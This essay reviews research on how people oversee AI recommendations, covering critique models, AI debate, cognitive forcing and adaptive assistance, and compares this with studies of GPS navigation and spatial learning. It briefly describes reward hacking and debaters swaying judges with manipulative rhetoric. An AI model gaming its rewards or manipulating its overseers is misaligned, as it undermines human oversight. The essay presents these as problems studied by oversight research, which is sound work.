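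| Diverting a flight | Whether the runway is long enough and the fuel will last | Which airport is best in this emergency |
| Diagnosing a skin lesion | Whether the record is complete | What the lesion probably is, and whether to order a biopsy |

Even in mathematics, the checks do not cover everything. In *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of AI-generated results, OpenAI warns that some results without a Lean version "could have issues".

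In the flight and lesion cases, the decisive evidence comes only after the decision. A pilot cannot land at three airports to compare them, and a doctor gets a biopsy result only after deciding that the lesion is suspicious enough to biopsy. When an overseer follows a directive in these cases, no machine can catch a mistake in the judgement itself.

The database deletion is in between. The company could copy its systems, remove the old customer table from the copy, and run a night's jobs there. The billing job would fail, and the engineer would learn that step 4 is wrong even if she had never heard of the billing job. But the trial would miss the year-end tax report unless someone knew to run that too.

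## The case for better checking of recommendations

When no machine can test an AI's recommendation in advance, a person still has to judge it. People who favour better checking would keep the recommendation but change how the overseer tests it. Some favour assisted checking, in which a second AI looks for flaws or argues the opposite case. Others would use timing to protect the overseer's own judgement, for example by showing her the recommendation only after she has written down her own answer.

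### Why judging can be easier than producing

Suppose a model has sorted 30 words into alphabetical order and made one mistake. Sorting them again takes a few minutes, but if a critic points to two neighbouring words in the wrong order, anyone can confirm the mistake at a glance. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) used alphabetical lists as one of their test tasks for AI critics in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. They also note that in programming, it is easier to verify a bug that someone has pointed out than to find it.

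This only helps show that something is wrong. One misplaced pair is enough to prove that the list is faulty, but checking a single pair can't prove that the whole list is correct. If the critic raises no objection, the overseer learns only that the critic did not find one.

A critique can also be mistaken, and so can the reply to it. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) therefore proposed that two AIs argue in front of a human judge, each pointing out flaws in the other's case, until the dispute narrows to a question the judge can settle. Their central claim is that in such a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

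One example is counting prime numbers. There are six primes below 16: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose one AI, Alice, claims there are seven. She must say how many lie in each half of the range. Her opponent, Bob, picks a half where she is wrong, and she must then do the same for that half.

| Range in dispute | Alice's claim | How she divides it | True numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 | 4 and 2 |
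| 8–15 | 3 | 2 in 8–11, 1 in 12–15 | 1 and 1 |
| 8–11 | 2 | 1 in 8–9, 1 in 10–11 | 0 and 1 |
| 8–9 | 1 | 8 is not prime, 9 is | Neither is prime |

The judge only has to check that Alice's numbers add up and that 9 is 3 × 3. Alice cannot hide the error, because if her total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong too. For numbers up to about a million, the debate would take 20 such steps, and the judge would still test only one number.

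The judge in this example still has to know what a prime number is, and few real disputes divide this neatly. Irving and his co-authors offered their mathematical results as analogies and left the question of whether debate works with human judges to experiments.

### Critiques written by models

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise summaries that covered one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. In one example, the summary places a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique points out that the setting is a video game.

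They then asked people to find as many flaws in summaries as possible, either alone or with eight AI critiques. In some summaries, the writer had deliberately hidden a flaw and recorded what it was. People found the hidden flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with the critiques. The writers judged 71% of the assisted reviewers' criticisms to be valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted reviewers', so the assisted reviewers did not simply accept whatever the model suggested. The 45% is close to a catch rate for AI errors, except that people had planted these flaws.

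The researchers also found signs that their models could often recognise a bad answer without being able to explain what was wrong with it. This limits how much a critic can help an overseer, who can use only the objections it states. Larger models did not clearly close the gap.

Two years later, in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested critiques on code. They paid contractors to hide subtle bugs in Python programs that ChatGPT had written, then had other contractors review the programs. The reviewers reported a median of five years' Python experience and typically spent about 50 minutes on each program. CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to write critiques, still caught many more of the hidden bugs than they did.

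In a test on naturally occurring bugs, reviewers who started from CriticGPT's critique and edited it covered the problems more fully than reviewers who worked alone. They also reported more imaginary bugs and trivial complaints, though fewer than CriticGPT by itself.

False alarms matter most when real errors are rare. Suppose a critic reviews 100 migration steps, of which 5 are bad, and flags 4 of the bad steps and 10 good ones. An engineer who accepts every flag blocks 10 good steps to stop 4 bad ones. If she can settle each flag in five minutes by reading a line of code, she spends 70 minutes and blocks only the 4 bad steps.

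The CriticGPT study does not show how well this would work for an error like the one in the database plan. Its programs were mostly short, and the critic could not look through other files, which in the database plan would include the billing job's code. CriticGPT is also an early model, so its scores are weak evidence of what a critic could find now.

### Debates between models

The first experiment to show a clear benefit from debate used human debaters. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) asked judges questions about science-fiction stories they had not read. Two debaters who had read the story argued for different answers. Many of the debaters came from New York University's debate team. They could reveal short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. For comparison, other sessions had a single adviser, who argued for the right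 answer half the time and the wrong answer otherwise.

Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after questioning a single adviser. When the single adviser argued for the wrong answer, judges rejected it 60% of the time. In about half of the mistakes with a single adviser, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest adviser. In a debate, the opponent has a strong incentive to reveal that evidence.

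The advantage disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the humans. Judges scored 78% with debate and 80% with one adviser. GPT-4 quoted less useful evidence and often failed to answer its opponent's arguments. It was also unconvincing when it argued alone for the wrong answer, and judges were still right 87% of the time.

Stronger AI debaters restored debate's advantage. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4-Turbo to generate 16 versions of each argument and kept the most persuasive. Human judges answered 88% of questions correctly with debate, 78% with one adviser and 60% with neither. With debate, they came close to the accuracy of people who read such stories in full, which is about 89% or a little higher, although they had read at most 900 words of argument instead of the story.

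In tests with AI judges, Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, while more persuasive single advisers made them less accurate. Extra persuasiveness helped the debater arguing for the true answer more than the one arguing for the false answer. If that holds for other subjects, debate would become more useful as AI improves.

Overseers often start with a mistaken opinion, unlike people judging a story they have not read. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people with firm views on COVID-19, half of them in line with mainstream science and half sceptical. The participants judged factual claims before and after hearing from GPT-4o, either in a debate or as a single adviser. Debate raised their accuracy from 63% to 70%, while a single adviser barely changed it (61% to 60%). In the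 140 sessions where a participant began with the right answer and the single adviser argued for the wrong one, the participant kept the right answer only 49% of the time.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports a larger set of experiments with 507 people. The topics were scientific and technological developments that few people know well, and about half of the participants began with a false general belief, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. After a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, accuracy rose from 41% to 58%. Among participants who questioned a single adviser, it went from 51% to 49%. Because the debate group started lower, the nine-point gap between the final scores is a fairer measure of debate's advantage than the debate group's full rise.

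Combining several people's verdicts, with more weight for confident ones, produced 65% accuracy. Letting people discuss the debate among themselves added nothing.

Having an AI judge the debates would be cheaper, but the results with AI judges are less consistent. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found that debate worked better than a single adviser on all nine tasks they tested. Debate also worked better than an AI judge answering alone when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not, but it helped little or not at all on the other tasks. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85% to 90% but produced no clear gain for most of the other AI judges.

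Other researchers use debate to train models. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Carro and colleagues present what they describe as the first evidence that such training reduces reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without doing the task properly. AI judges provide the feedback, so the result concerns how models behave, not how well human overseers judge.

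The experiments with human judges are good evidence that someone who knows little about a subject can judge a dispute about it. But the researchers made sure that one side of every debate argued for the right answer, and nobody does that for the engineer. If both models have overlooked the billing job, the one assigned to oppose the deletion may raise only weak objections, and she will reasonably reject them. The judges also chose between two given answers, while the engineer may need to find a third, such as moving the billing job first.

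### When an explanation helps

An explanation can make a bad recommendation more convincing without making it easier to check. The coding agent might justify step 4 by explaining that every record is now in the new table, so the old one is redundant. The records have all been copied, but the old table is not redundant, and the engineer would have to search the code to find that out. If the agent instead showed her a log of every program that had read the old table in the past month, she would see the billing job in a minute or two.

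The engineer has limited time, so the cost of checking largely determines whether she checks at all. If a check always reveals an error, it is worth doing when

t < e × L

where t is the time the check takes and, as before, e is the AI's error rate and L is the cost of a missed error, here in hours of repair. With a 5% chance of error and a 20-hour repair, she should spend up to an hour on a check. If the agent improves and errs only 1% of the time, she should spend no more than 12 minutes. So as AI gets more reliable, an explanation has to make checking quicker, or a sensible overseer will stop doing it.

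*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared kinds of help for people who check AI-written text for factual errors. People relied too heavily on the AI when they saw its verdict, confidence and explanation. They placed their trust better when they saw only search results and other evidence. A reader can check a claim against a search result but not against a confidence score. Showing evidence without a verdict is also close to what supporters of overviews want.

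Some recommendations, such as which airport to divert to in an emergency, remain expensive to verify however well the AI explains them.

### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Even an easy check doesn't help if the overseer accepts the recommendation without thinking. Hospitals have tried to prevent snap judgements in diagnosis with checklists and required pauses. Psychologists call such procedures cognitive forcing because they make people think before they decide.

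Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested cognitive forcing with AI advice. They showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate with a similar-tasting, low-carbohydrate one. A simulated AI gave advice, but for a quarter of the meals it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate and recommended replacing something else.

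Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, in some cases with a warning when the AI was unsure. Others used one of three forcing designs:

- They answered first, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.
- They waited 30 seconds for the suggestion to appear.
- They saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button to ask for it.

Another group had no AI. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove. The figures in the middle row are approximate because they are calculated from the other two rows using the formula for overall accuracy.

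| | No AI | Immediate suggestion and explanation | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was right | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong (catch rate) | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Cognitive forcing more than tripled the catch rate, but people without AI still caught almost twice as many of the same errors. Among people with AI help, overall accuracy was practically the same with or without forcing. Forcing seems to have slightly reduced accuracy when the AI was right, although a difference that small could be chance. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the study gives no reason to prefer having people answer before they see the AI's suggestion over making them wait for it or ask for it.

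Buçinca and colleagues also concluded that people disliked the designs that helped them most. Their evidence for this is mainly correlational. People who liked and trusted a system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. On average, participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than immediate suggestions, but did not trust or like them significantly less.

The benefits also varied with people's need for cognition, which is how much they enjoy effortful thinking. Forcing helped both high and low scorers find the right ingredient when the AI was wrong. But only the high scorers clearly improved at the full task of choosing the ingredient and the best replacement, from 2% to 11%.

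These were quick decisions about food, and no professional's job depended on them. The result may not apply to experts, since cognitive forcing failed to help physicians in a 2026 trial.

### Adapting the help to the person

If forcing helps some people more than others and wastes time when the AI is right, a system could use it selectively. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes such a system, which Buçinca, Gajos and Malaya built with reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns from feedback which actions work best. The software learns from records of earlier decisions that people made with AI help, and the designer chooses whether to train it for accurate decisions now or for improvement in people's own skill.

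According to Harvard's engineering school (SEAS), the system uses a person's skill, their need for cognition and the AI's confidence to select whether to show a full recommendation, give part of an explanation or withhold the answer. For instance, it might withhold the answer from a skilled person when the AI's confidence is low, and show a beginner a full recommendation when the AI's confidence is high.

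Two online experiments, with 316 and 964 people, tested it by having participants choose exercise programmes for fictional patients. In both, the version designed for accuracy led to significantly better decisions than always showing a recommendation with an explanation. In many cases, people using it did better than either people or the AI alone.

Another version aimed to help people learn, but the school's announcement gives no result for learning. Helping people learn can conflict with helping them decide correctly today. If the AI is confident and right, showing its answer is the surest way to a correct decision now, but withholding it may teach the person more. A company that measures only today's decisions would probably show the answer.

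### What the overseer still has to know

Answering first protects only the knowledge an overseer already has. An engineer who knows about the billing job can note the job before step 4 appears. A colleague who has never heard of it will write that the table is safe to delete. When the agent then recommends deleting the table, he may become more confident because he thinks two independent judgements agree.

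A critic can point out the billing job to the colleague, which is the main advantage of assisted checking over forcing. He also needs less knowledge to settle an objection than to think of it himself. But a reviewer may lack even that much. McAleese and colleagues noticed that some of their experienced reviewers did not know the particular Python libraries in the code. If a critic had flagged a subtle misuse of such a library, those reviewers would have had to look it up or trust the critic. And if the critic misses the billing job, the colleague doesn't know enough to notice the omission.

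Supporters of assisted checking also have to concede that a critique can persuade people without informing them. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that manipulative rhetoric moved human judges towards whichever side used it, right or wrong. Shi and colleagues found that some kinds of help do not raise the share of errors people catch.

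Better AI improves the critic's work but also makes the judge's task harder. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison of oversight methods in four games. Debate succeeded most often for a given gap in strength between overseer and AI, but every method succeeded less often as the overseen AI grew stronger.

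## Do people learn less of a place when they are told each turn?

The less overseers know, the more they depend on critics and other help with checking, so it matters whether following directives leaves people knowing less. The most direct tests come from navigation studies, in which researchers guide people through an unfamiliar place in different ways and then examine what they learned.

Researchers usually test survey knowledge by asking people to point towards places out of sight, or to draw a map from memory. Guessing produces an average pointing error of 90°, so someone who is 80° off has almost no idea where a place lies. To test route knowledge, researchers ask people for the turns or landmarks along the way.

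### GPS against maps and direct experience

In an often-cited experiment from 2008, Toru Ishikawa and three colleagues had people walk to goals on real streets. One group used a mobile GPS device, another used a paper map, and the third had learned the routes by direct experience. All three groups reached the goals equally well, but the GPS users walked farther and stopped more often than either of the other groups. They also judged directions less accurately and drew poorer maps, though *GPS use and navigation ability*, a review by Miola, Muffato and colleagues (2024), reports these last two differences only in comparison with the direct-experience group.

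Later accounts sometimes claim more. For example, Clemenson, Maselli and colleagues write in *Rethinking GPS navigation* (2021) that the GPS users also understood the layout of the routes worse than the map users did. The experiment is better evidence that people learn less from a GPS than from experience of the route itself, which a first-time visitor doesn't have. Ishikawa (2019) compared GPS and paper maps directly by having the same people use both. According to Miola and colleagues, participants took longer and strayed from the route more often with the GPS than with the map, but judged directions equally well.

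Two experiments by Stefan Münzer and colleagues suggest that people learn more about a place from a map than from turn-by-turn directions. In 2006, they compared people who followed computer directions with people who used a map. According to the summary in *Spatial Learning with Orientation Maps* (Löwen, Krukar and Schwering, 2019), both groups remembered the route well, but only the map users also learned the layout.

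In 2012, Münzer's group took people on a tour of a real environment with one of three displays. The first gave turn instructions from the walker's own viewpoint, the second showed a map, and the third showed only a direction, like a compass. Schwering and colleagues report that people with turn instructions remembered the route better and made fewer wayfinding errors than people with the map or compass, but learned less of the layout. The compass helped people learn the layout even though it didn't show it.

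*Relationships between Methods for Presenting Information on Navigation Tools and Users' Wayfinding Behavior* (Ishikawa and Takahashi, 2013) compared a tool that showed the route to the goal with a paper map on which users had to plan the route themselves. People with the route tool followed the route it showed and were worse at recognising scenes from their walk. This shows that they took in less of what they passed, though recognising scenes is not the same as having survey knowledge.

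People who most need help with navigation can struggle when left to find their own way. In *Methods for Presenting Destinations in Pedestrian Tourist Navigation*, Takahashi and Ishikawa tested a phone display that showed only an arrow towards the destination. People with a poor sense of direction tended to walk farther with it.

### The pooled evidence

Miola and colleagues found 23 studies of GPS use and navigation ability and pooled the 18 that had enough data. People who used GPS more, or used it in an experiment, knew less about the environment (r = −0.18, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.28 to −0.08). They also rated their own sense of direction lower (r = −0.25, from −0.39 to −0.12). The correlation with wayfinding performance was not statistically significant (r = 0.07, from −0.28 to 0.41), and its interval is wide enough to include both a substantial benefit and a substantial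 harm.

A correlation of −0.18 is small, accounting for about 3% of the variation in people's knowledge. If it came from an experiment with two equal groups, a randomly chosen person without GPS would know more than a randomly chosen GPS user about 60% of the time.

The figure also mixes experiments with studies that only correlate people's use of GPS with their knowledge. All five of the correlational studies found that heavier users knew less, but like the survey by Topete and colleagues, they cannot show which causes which. The result for sense of direction has the same problem, and it rests almost entirely on people's descriptions of themselves. Experiments are the better guide to cause and effect, and the six that compared groups on knowledge of the environment split evenly:

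| GPS compared with | Result for GPS users |
|---|---|
| Direct experience (2008) | Worse at judging directions and drawing maps |
| Map and compass displays (2012) | Worse at learning the layout |
| Paper map (2019) | No difference in judging directions |
| No aid, after three months of using navigation glasses (2018) | No difference in judging directions |
| No aid (2013) | Better at judging directions |
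| Asking people for directions (2019) | Drew more paths, but no more landmarks |

Neither of the two favourable results is strong evidence that turn directions teach people a layout. In the 2013 experiment, participants could still use the GPS during the test, so it measured performance with the aid. In the last experiment, the comparison group was also following directions, but from people. Of the four remaining results, two were unfavourable to GPS and two showed no difference.

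The quality of the research is another reason for caution. Miola and colleagues judged that 69% of the 23 studies had a moderate or high risk of bias. Only seven of the 11 experiments reported assigning people to conditions at random, and only one reported how reliable its measures were. None reported keeping either participants or researchers unaware of who had which aid. Participants will always know whether they are using a GPS, but researchers can keep that information from whoever scores the maps. The reviewers add that their checklist was designed mainly for health research and doesn't fit these experiments perfectly.

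Eight experiments measured wayfinding performance while people were using GPS, and in six of them the GPS users did better, for example by making fewer driving errors or finding the exit of a maze sooner. People who favour directives can cite these results, but they provide little evidence about how much people remember of a place, because few studies have tested how well people find their way after the GPS is gone.

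### Adding the surroundings to the directions

If turn directions teach people little about the layout, designers could keep the directions and add context. For the engineer, a step such as "delete the old customer table" might also list the programs that read the table. Researchers in Münster, Germany, have tested several ways of adding context to turn directions.

Schwering and colleagues began with the written directions described earlier, for a route across a German city. Thirty people read one of three versions: turn-by-turn, orientation, or a "skeletal" version that mentioned landmarks only where readers needed them to find the route. They then imagined standing at points along the route, without walking it, and indicated the directions of the start and destination. The average error was 77° with turn-by-turn directions, 69° with skeletal and 57° with orientation. The pattern fits the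 theory, but with only about ten people per group it could easily be chance (p = 0.23).

A larger test on real streets found no overall gain from showing people where distant landmarks were. Sixty people walked through Münster with a phone that showed part of a map and a short written instruction. For half of them, symbols at the edge of the screen also showed the direction of distant landmarks, such as the zoo. Afterwards, everyone pointed towards 11 landmarks. People who had seen the symbols were off by 38° on average and the others by 33°, a difference that was not statistically significant.

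The comparison group may have had some advantages. Its members more often declined to point at a landmark they were unsure of, and the researchers left those trials out. The app also warned both groups every two minutes that the device was unstable and told them to stay oriented, so even people without the symbols had a reason to watch their surroundings.

The symbols did affect the pattern of errors. With the symbols, someone who was far off on one landmark was more likely to be far off on the others (the average correlation between errors was 0.63, compared with 0.28 without them). Schwering and colleagues take this as a sign that the symbols helped people form a more coherent picture of the city. But a coherent picture can still be wrong. If a walker's mental map is rotated by 40°, the landmarks fit together but are all in the wrong direction.

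Löwen and colleagues found a modest benefit in a driving simulator. They had 66 people each drive three routes of about 4 to 10 kilometres through a virtual model of two German towns and the countryside between them, following a line on a navigation map. Each person had either a standard map or one that highlighted landmarks along the route, larger structures such as the main road network and the city centre, or both.

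Highlighting only the larger structures reduced the average pointing error from 56° with the standard map to 48°, a result at the edge of statistical significance. When the map also highlighted landmarks along the route, the average error was 55°, hardly better than with the standard map, though the interaction between the two kinds of highlighting was not significant. Highlighting the route landmarks did not improve pointing, but it increased the share of them that people put in their sketches by about 22 percentage points.

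These gains had no measurable downside. Drivers reported similar mental workload with all four maps, and nobody took more than two wrong turns. The paper doesn't compare driving times. The experiment shows that drivers learn more from some maps than from others, but because every driver had a map, it doesn't show whether they learn more from maps than from spoken directions.

Krukar, Anacta and Schwering (2020), in *The effect of orientation instructions on the recall and reuse of route...*, made the comparison with turn-by-turn directions at a laptop. They showed 84 people an animated journey of about six kilometres through a fictional city. A dot moved along a map while a voice gave directions of one of three kinds:

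- Turn-by-turn directions gave street names and distances, such as "turn right and drive for 650 m".
- Chunked directions combined several steps into one and sometimes used landmarks, as in "turn right at the third intersection" or "turn right at the church".
- Orientation directions related the route to the rest of the city, for example by telling the driver to head towards the centre and turn just before a church inside it.

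The participants then drew the route for someone who didn't know the area. All three versions of the map marked the same 12 landmarks along the route. On average, people drew 2.9 of them after turn-by-turn directions, 6.9 after chunked directions and 9 after orientation directions. The orientation group also drew, on average, 2.2 of the three distant landmarks that only their version included. Two raters who did not know which directions each person had received judged 6 of the 28 turn-by-turn sketches good, compared with 16 of the chunked sketches and 21 of the orientation ones.

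People who learned more about the surroundings did not remember less of the route, unlike in Münzer's 2012 experiment. But participants knew they would have to describe the route, which gave them a reason to memorise it, and they had no traffic to watch. Krukar and colleagues also did not control how long people spent on each version, so some of the difference may come from extra study time. The experiment cannot show whether the richer directions would cause wrong turns, because nobody had to find their way.

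The chunked directions still told people what to do, but they more than doubled the number of landmarks people drew. People's sketches contained little of the city beyond the route, though. This suggests that better-written steps might help an overseer remember the procedure while teaching her little about the rest of the system.

### Guidance without turn instructions

Clemenson and colleagues tested an aid that gives no turn instructions. They sent 53 people on a scavenger hunt for five places on Microsoft's campus near Seattle. Twenty-four were interns who had been there less than three weeks, and the rest were employees who had worked there for at least six months. About half of each group heard turn directions from an experimenter who walked with them. The others heard an audio beacon, a continuous sound that seemed to come from the direction of the next place, and chose their own paths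 towards it.

| | Interns, spoken turns | Interns, beacon | Employees, spoken turns | Employees, beacon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing error at the starting point | 37° | 17° | 21° | 22° |
| Pointing error at an unfamiliar spot | 51° | 34° | 35° | 31° |
| Average error when marking the places on a map | 178 m | 86 m | 108 m | 88 m |

The interns learned much more with the beacon and walked no farther, as all four groups averaged about 2.3 kilometres. The researchers reported no comparison of walking times or mental effort, so the beacon may have had drawbacks they did not measure.

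The sample was also smaller than the 80 people the researchers had calculated they needed. Interns with the beacon improved their pointing by 36° between the start and end of the hunt, compared with 14° for interns with spoken turns, but this difference in improvement was not statistically significant.

The employees' results may matter more for AI oversight. Before the hunt, they were no better than the interns at pointing to the five places. Yet after following spoken turns, they did about as well as colleagues who had used the beacon, probably because they already knew the campus and could fit each turn into that knowledge. If so, an experienced engineer might learn much more from an agent's directives than a new colleague who followed the same steps. This inference is tentative because each group had so few people.

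Phone apps offer a more familiar alternative to turn instructions called route preview, which shows the chosen route and the walker's position on a map but doesn't indicate when to turn. *Evaluating route preview as an alternative to turn-by-turn navigation in pedestrian mobility* (Savino, de Bellis and colleagues, 2026) compared it with turn-by-turn directions in Google Maps. The 195 participants had recently enrolled at Monash University in Melbourne. Each walked one of 20 routes, about 1.5 kilometres long, while a fellow student followed and counted mistakes and glances at the phone.

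The two groups did almost equally well. Route preview users made an average of 1.05 navigation errors, compared with 1.27 for people with turn-by-turn directions, and both groups looked at their phones about 13 times. When they sketched the route afterwards, they got 87% and 86% of the turns right. None of these differences was statistically significant. So dropping the turn instructions did not clearly lead to more errors, take more attention or help people learn the route.

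The result is weaker evidence against the case for overviews than it may seem. The study was too small to detect anything but a large effect, and both groups remembered the turns so well that there was little room for improvement. Most importantly, Savino and colleagues tested memory of the route, and someone could have drawn every turn correctly without knowing which direction the campus was in. They did not ask anyone to point to unseen places or work out a shortcut.

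In a separate survey of 222 Americans, Savino and colleagues found that 76% preferred route preview in familiar areas, but only 30% did in unfamiliar ones. So people tend to choose turn instructions in the places where they have most to learn. This is reasonable if they want to arrive on time, but it means newcomers may not pick a design that would teach them more.

### Why turn directions might teach less

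According to The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, Ishikawa and his colleagues suggested three practical reasons for the poor results of GPS in 2008: participants were not used to the technology, the screen was too small to show the walker's location and destination together at all times, and its constant updates encouraged people to look down instead of around.

Other researchers think the problem lies in the guidance itself. Krukar and colleagues list several of their proposals: following a device divides people's attention, it leaves their working memory idle, and the device makes the decisions that would have helped them learn. They cite Münzer's 2006 experiment and a 2007 study by Parush, Ahuvia and Erev for the idea about working memory. They add their own explanation, that navigation systems give a different kind of information from the kind people use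 when describing a route to each other.

Small screens and unfamiliar devices may account for part of the 2008 result, but they cannot fully explain why people learn less when told each turn. In Clemenson and colleagues' experiment, a person spoke the turns aloud and nobody navigated by a map on a screen, yet the interns who followed spoken turns still learned less. Neither factor matters much for an engineer who reads an agent's plan on a large monitor every day.

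The evidence on divided attention is less clear. In an eye-tracking study in a virtual town, reviewed by Miola and colleagues, people who looked at the navigation map for longer were worse at pointing afterwards, but they may have looked longer because they were already lost. In a 2008 driving-simulator experiment by Oliver and Burnett, described by Krukar and colleagues, drivers learned more details of a route when the turn instructions included landmarks, without looking at the display more often. So the content of directions can change what people learn even when the display takes up no more of their attention.

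The Münster experiments also support the idea that the content of directions affects how much people learn. Nobody chose a route in either the simulator or the laptop study, so a difference in decision-making cannot explain why some groups learned more than others. The laptop study also shows that putting information on the screen may not be enough for people to learn it. The turn-by-turn group saw the same symbols for landmarks along the route as everyone else, but their spoken directions never mentioned the landmarks, and they drew fewer than a quarter of them.

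Several other results are consistent with the idea that making decisions helps people learn a place. People with the audio beacon chose their own paths, and people with Ishikawa and Takahashi's paper map planned their own routes. But the information they received also differed. The beacon constantly signaled the direction of the destination, which is close to what people had to judge in the pointing test. The paper map had no marked route, and its users may also have looked around more because they had no device to follow.

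None of these experiments gave everyone the same information about the surroundings and let only half of them choose the route, which is what it would take to separate the two explanations. The answer would affect how a coding agent should present its plan. If the information matters most, the agent could keep giving directives and mention in step 4 that the billing job reads the old customer table. If people learn mainly by deciding, the engineer might read that sentence, approve or reject the step, and soon forget it. She would learn more by working out part of the plan herself, though it would take her longer.

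## What brain studies of navigators show

Brain scans can show whether people who are told each turn still recall what they already know. The scans can't settle whether people learn a place by choosing the route or by getting more information about the surroundings. Researchers have also used scans and memory tests to look for lasting effects of years spent navigating with or without help.

### The hippocampus and the caudate nucleus

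The hippocampus, a curved structure deep in each half of the brain, is essential for remembering events and for learning where landmarks lie relative to one another. The nearby caudate nucleus supports habits such as riding a bicycle and, in navigation, learned responses such as "turn left at the bakery".

*Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (Dahmani and Bohbot, 2020) cites lesion studies as evidence that the two systems are separate. Damage to the circuit around the hippocampus impairs memory for layouts but spares learned turns, and damage to the circuit around the caudate nucleus does the reverse.

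The two systems roughly correspond to survey knowledge and route knowledge. Clemenson and colleagues note that researchers think the systems can work in parallel, which would fit Kim and Bock's finding that people learn routes and layout together.

### Planning a route and being told it

Javadi, Emo and colleagues (2017), in *Hippocampal and prefrontal processing of network topology to simulate the future*, scanned 24 people while they watched films of walks through Soho, in central London. The participants, who had known little or nothing of the area, studied its layout for a week and then took a two-hour tour with repeated tests. The scans, done the next day, measured changes in blood oxygen, an indirect sign of brain activity.

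Each person watched ten films of routes they had not walked. In five films, they saw a destination and had to press a button before each junction to show the best way there. They chose correctly about 80% of the time. In the other five, the researchers told them which button to press and asked them not to navigate. News reports compared this to using a satnav, though the study didn't use one.

The researchers described Soho as a network of connected streets and gave each street three scores. A made-up town shows how the scores differ. High Street and Market Street each have three dead-end lanes, and Bridge Street joins the two.

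| Measure | How to calculate it | High Street | Bridge Street | A dead-end lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | Number of streets directly connected to it | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Closeness | 1 ÷ total steps from it to every other street | 1/15 | 1/14 | 1/22 |
| Betweenness | Number of shortest routes between other streets that use it | 18 | 16 | 0 |

High Street has the most connections, but Bridge Street is closest to everything else.

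When people planned their own way, activity in the rear of the right hippocampus followed the change in degree as they entered a new street. In the made-up town, it would be higher when someone turned from Bridge Street into High Street (from 2 connections to 4) than when they turned from High Street into a lane (from 4 to 1). When people were told what to press, activity there showed no such pattern, and the difference between the two kinds of trip was statistically significant. Activity at the front of the right hippocampus followed changes in closeness, but the researchers could not separate the effect of closeness from that of other features of central streets, such as a long view ahead.

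The pattern probably came from memory rather than from the films. Eleven newcomers to Soho who watched the same films could not reliably tell whether a new street had more or fewer connections than the last, but two people who had done the training could.

Sometimes the film followed a worse street than the one a participant should have chosen, and the participant had to work out a new route. During these detours, activity in part of the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, was higher when there were more streets to consider just beyond the next junction, but it did not vary with the number of streets two junctions ahead. This pattern, too, was absent when people were told what to press.

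In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to how receiving navigation directions impacts on the brain*, the neuroscientist Dean Burnett said that the hippocampus is always active and that directions only prevent the extra activity that comes with complex navigation. He therefore called it misleading to say that satnavs "switch off" parts of the brain, as some coverage had suggested. The missing activity is not a sign of damage either, because the same 24 people took both guided and self-planned trips in one session, and their hippocampi responded normally on the trips they planned.

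The comparison also exaggerates the difference that a real satnav would make. A driver with a satnav can still think about where she is going, but half the time Javadi and colleagues gave participants a task that required no navigation. Instead of indicating the direction of a destination, participants had to say whether it sold drinks.

### What taxi drivers gain and lose

The best evidence that navigation can change the brain's structure comes from London's taxi drivers. To get a licence, they must learn what Londoners call "the Knowledge", which covers roughly 25,000 streets and thousands of places of interest.

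In 2000, Eleanor Maguire and colleagues compared licensed taxi drivers with other people. The drivers had more volume in the rear of the hippocampus and less at the front, according to *Occupational Neuroplasticity in the Human Brain*, a 2020 review. Both differences were larger in people who had driven a taxi for longer. That suggests the job caused the differences, but drivers with a large rear hippocampus might also have stayed in the job longer.

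Driving itself, or the stress and long hours of the job, could also have caused these differences. So in 2006, Maguire's group compared taxi drivers with London bus drivers, who spend as much time driving but on fixed routes. *Does hippocampal volume explain performance differences on hippocampal-dependant tasks?* (Clark, Monk and colleagues, 2020) reports that the taxi drivers again had more volume at the rear and less at the front. This is the closest the taxi research comes to comparing maps with directives. But bus drivers know their routes by heart, unlike someone who follows new instructions every day, and most have never spent years memorising a city.

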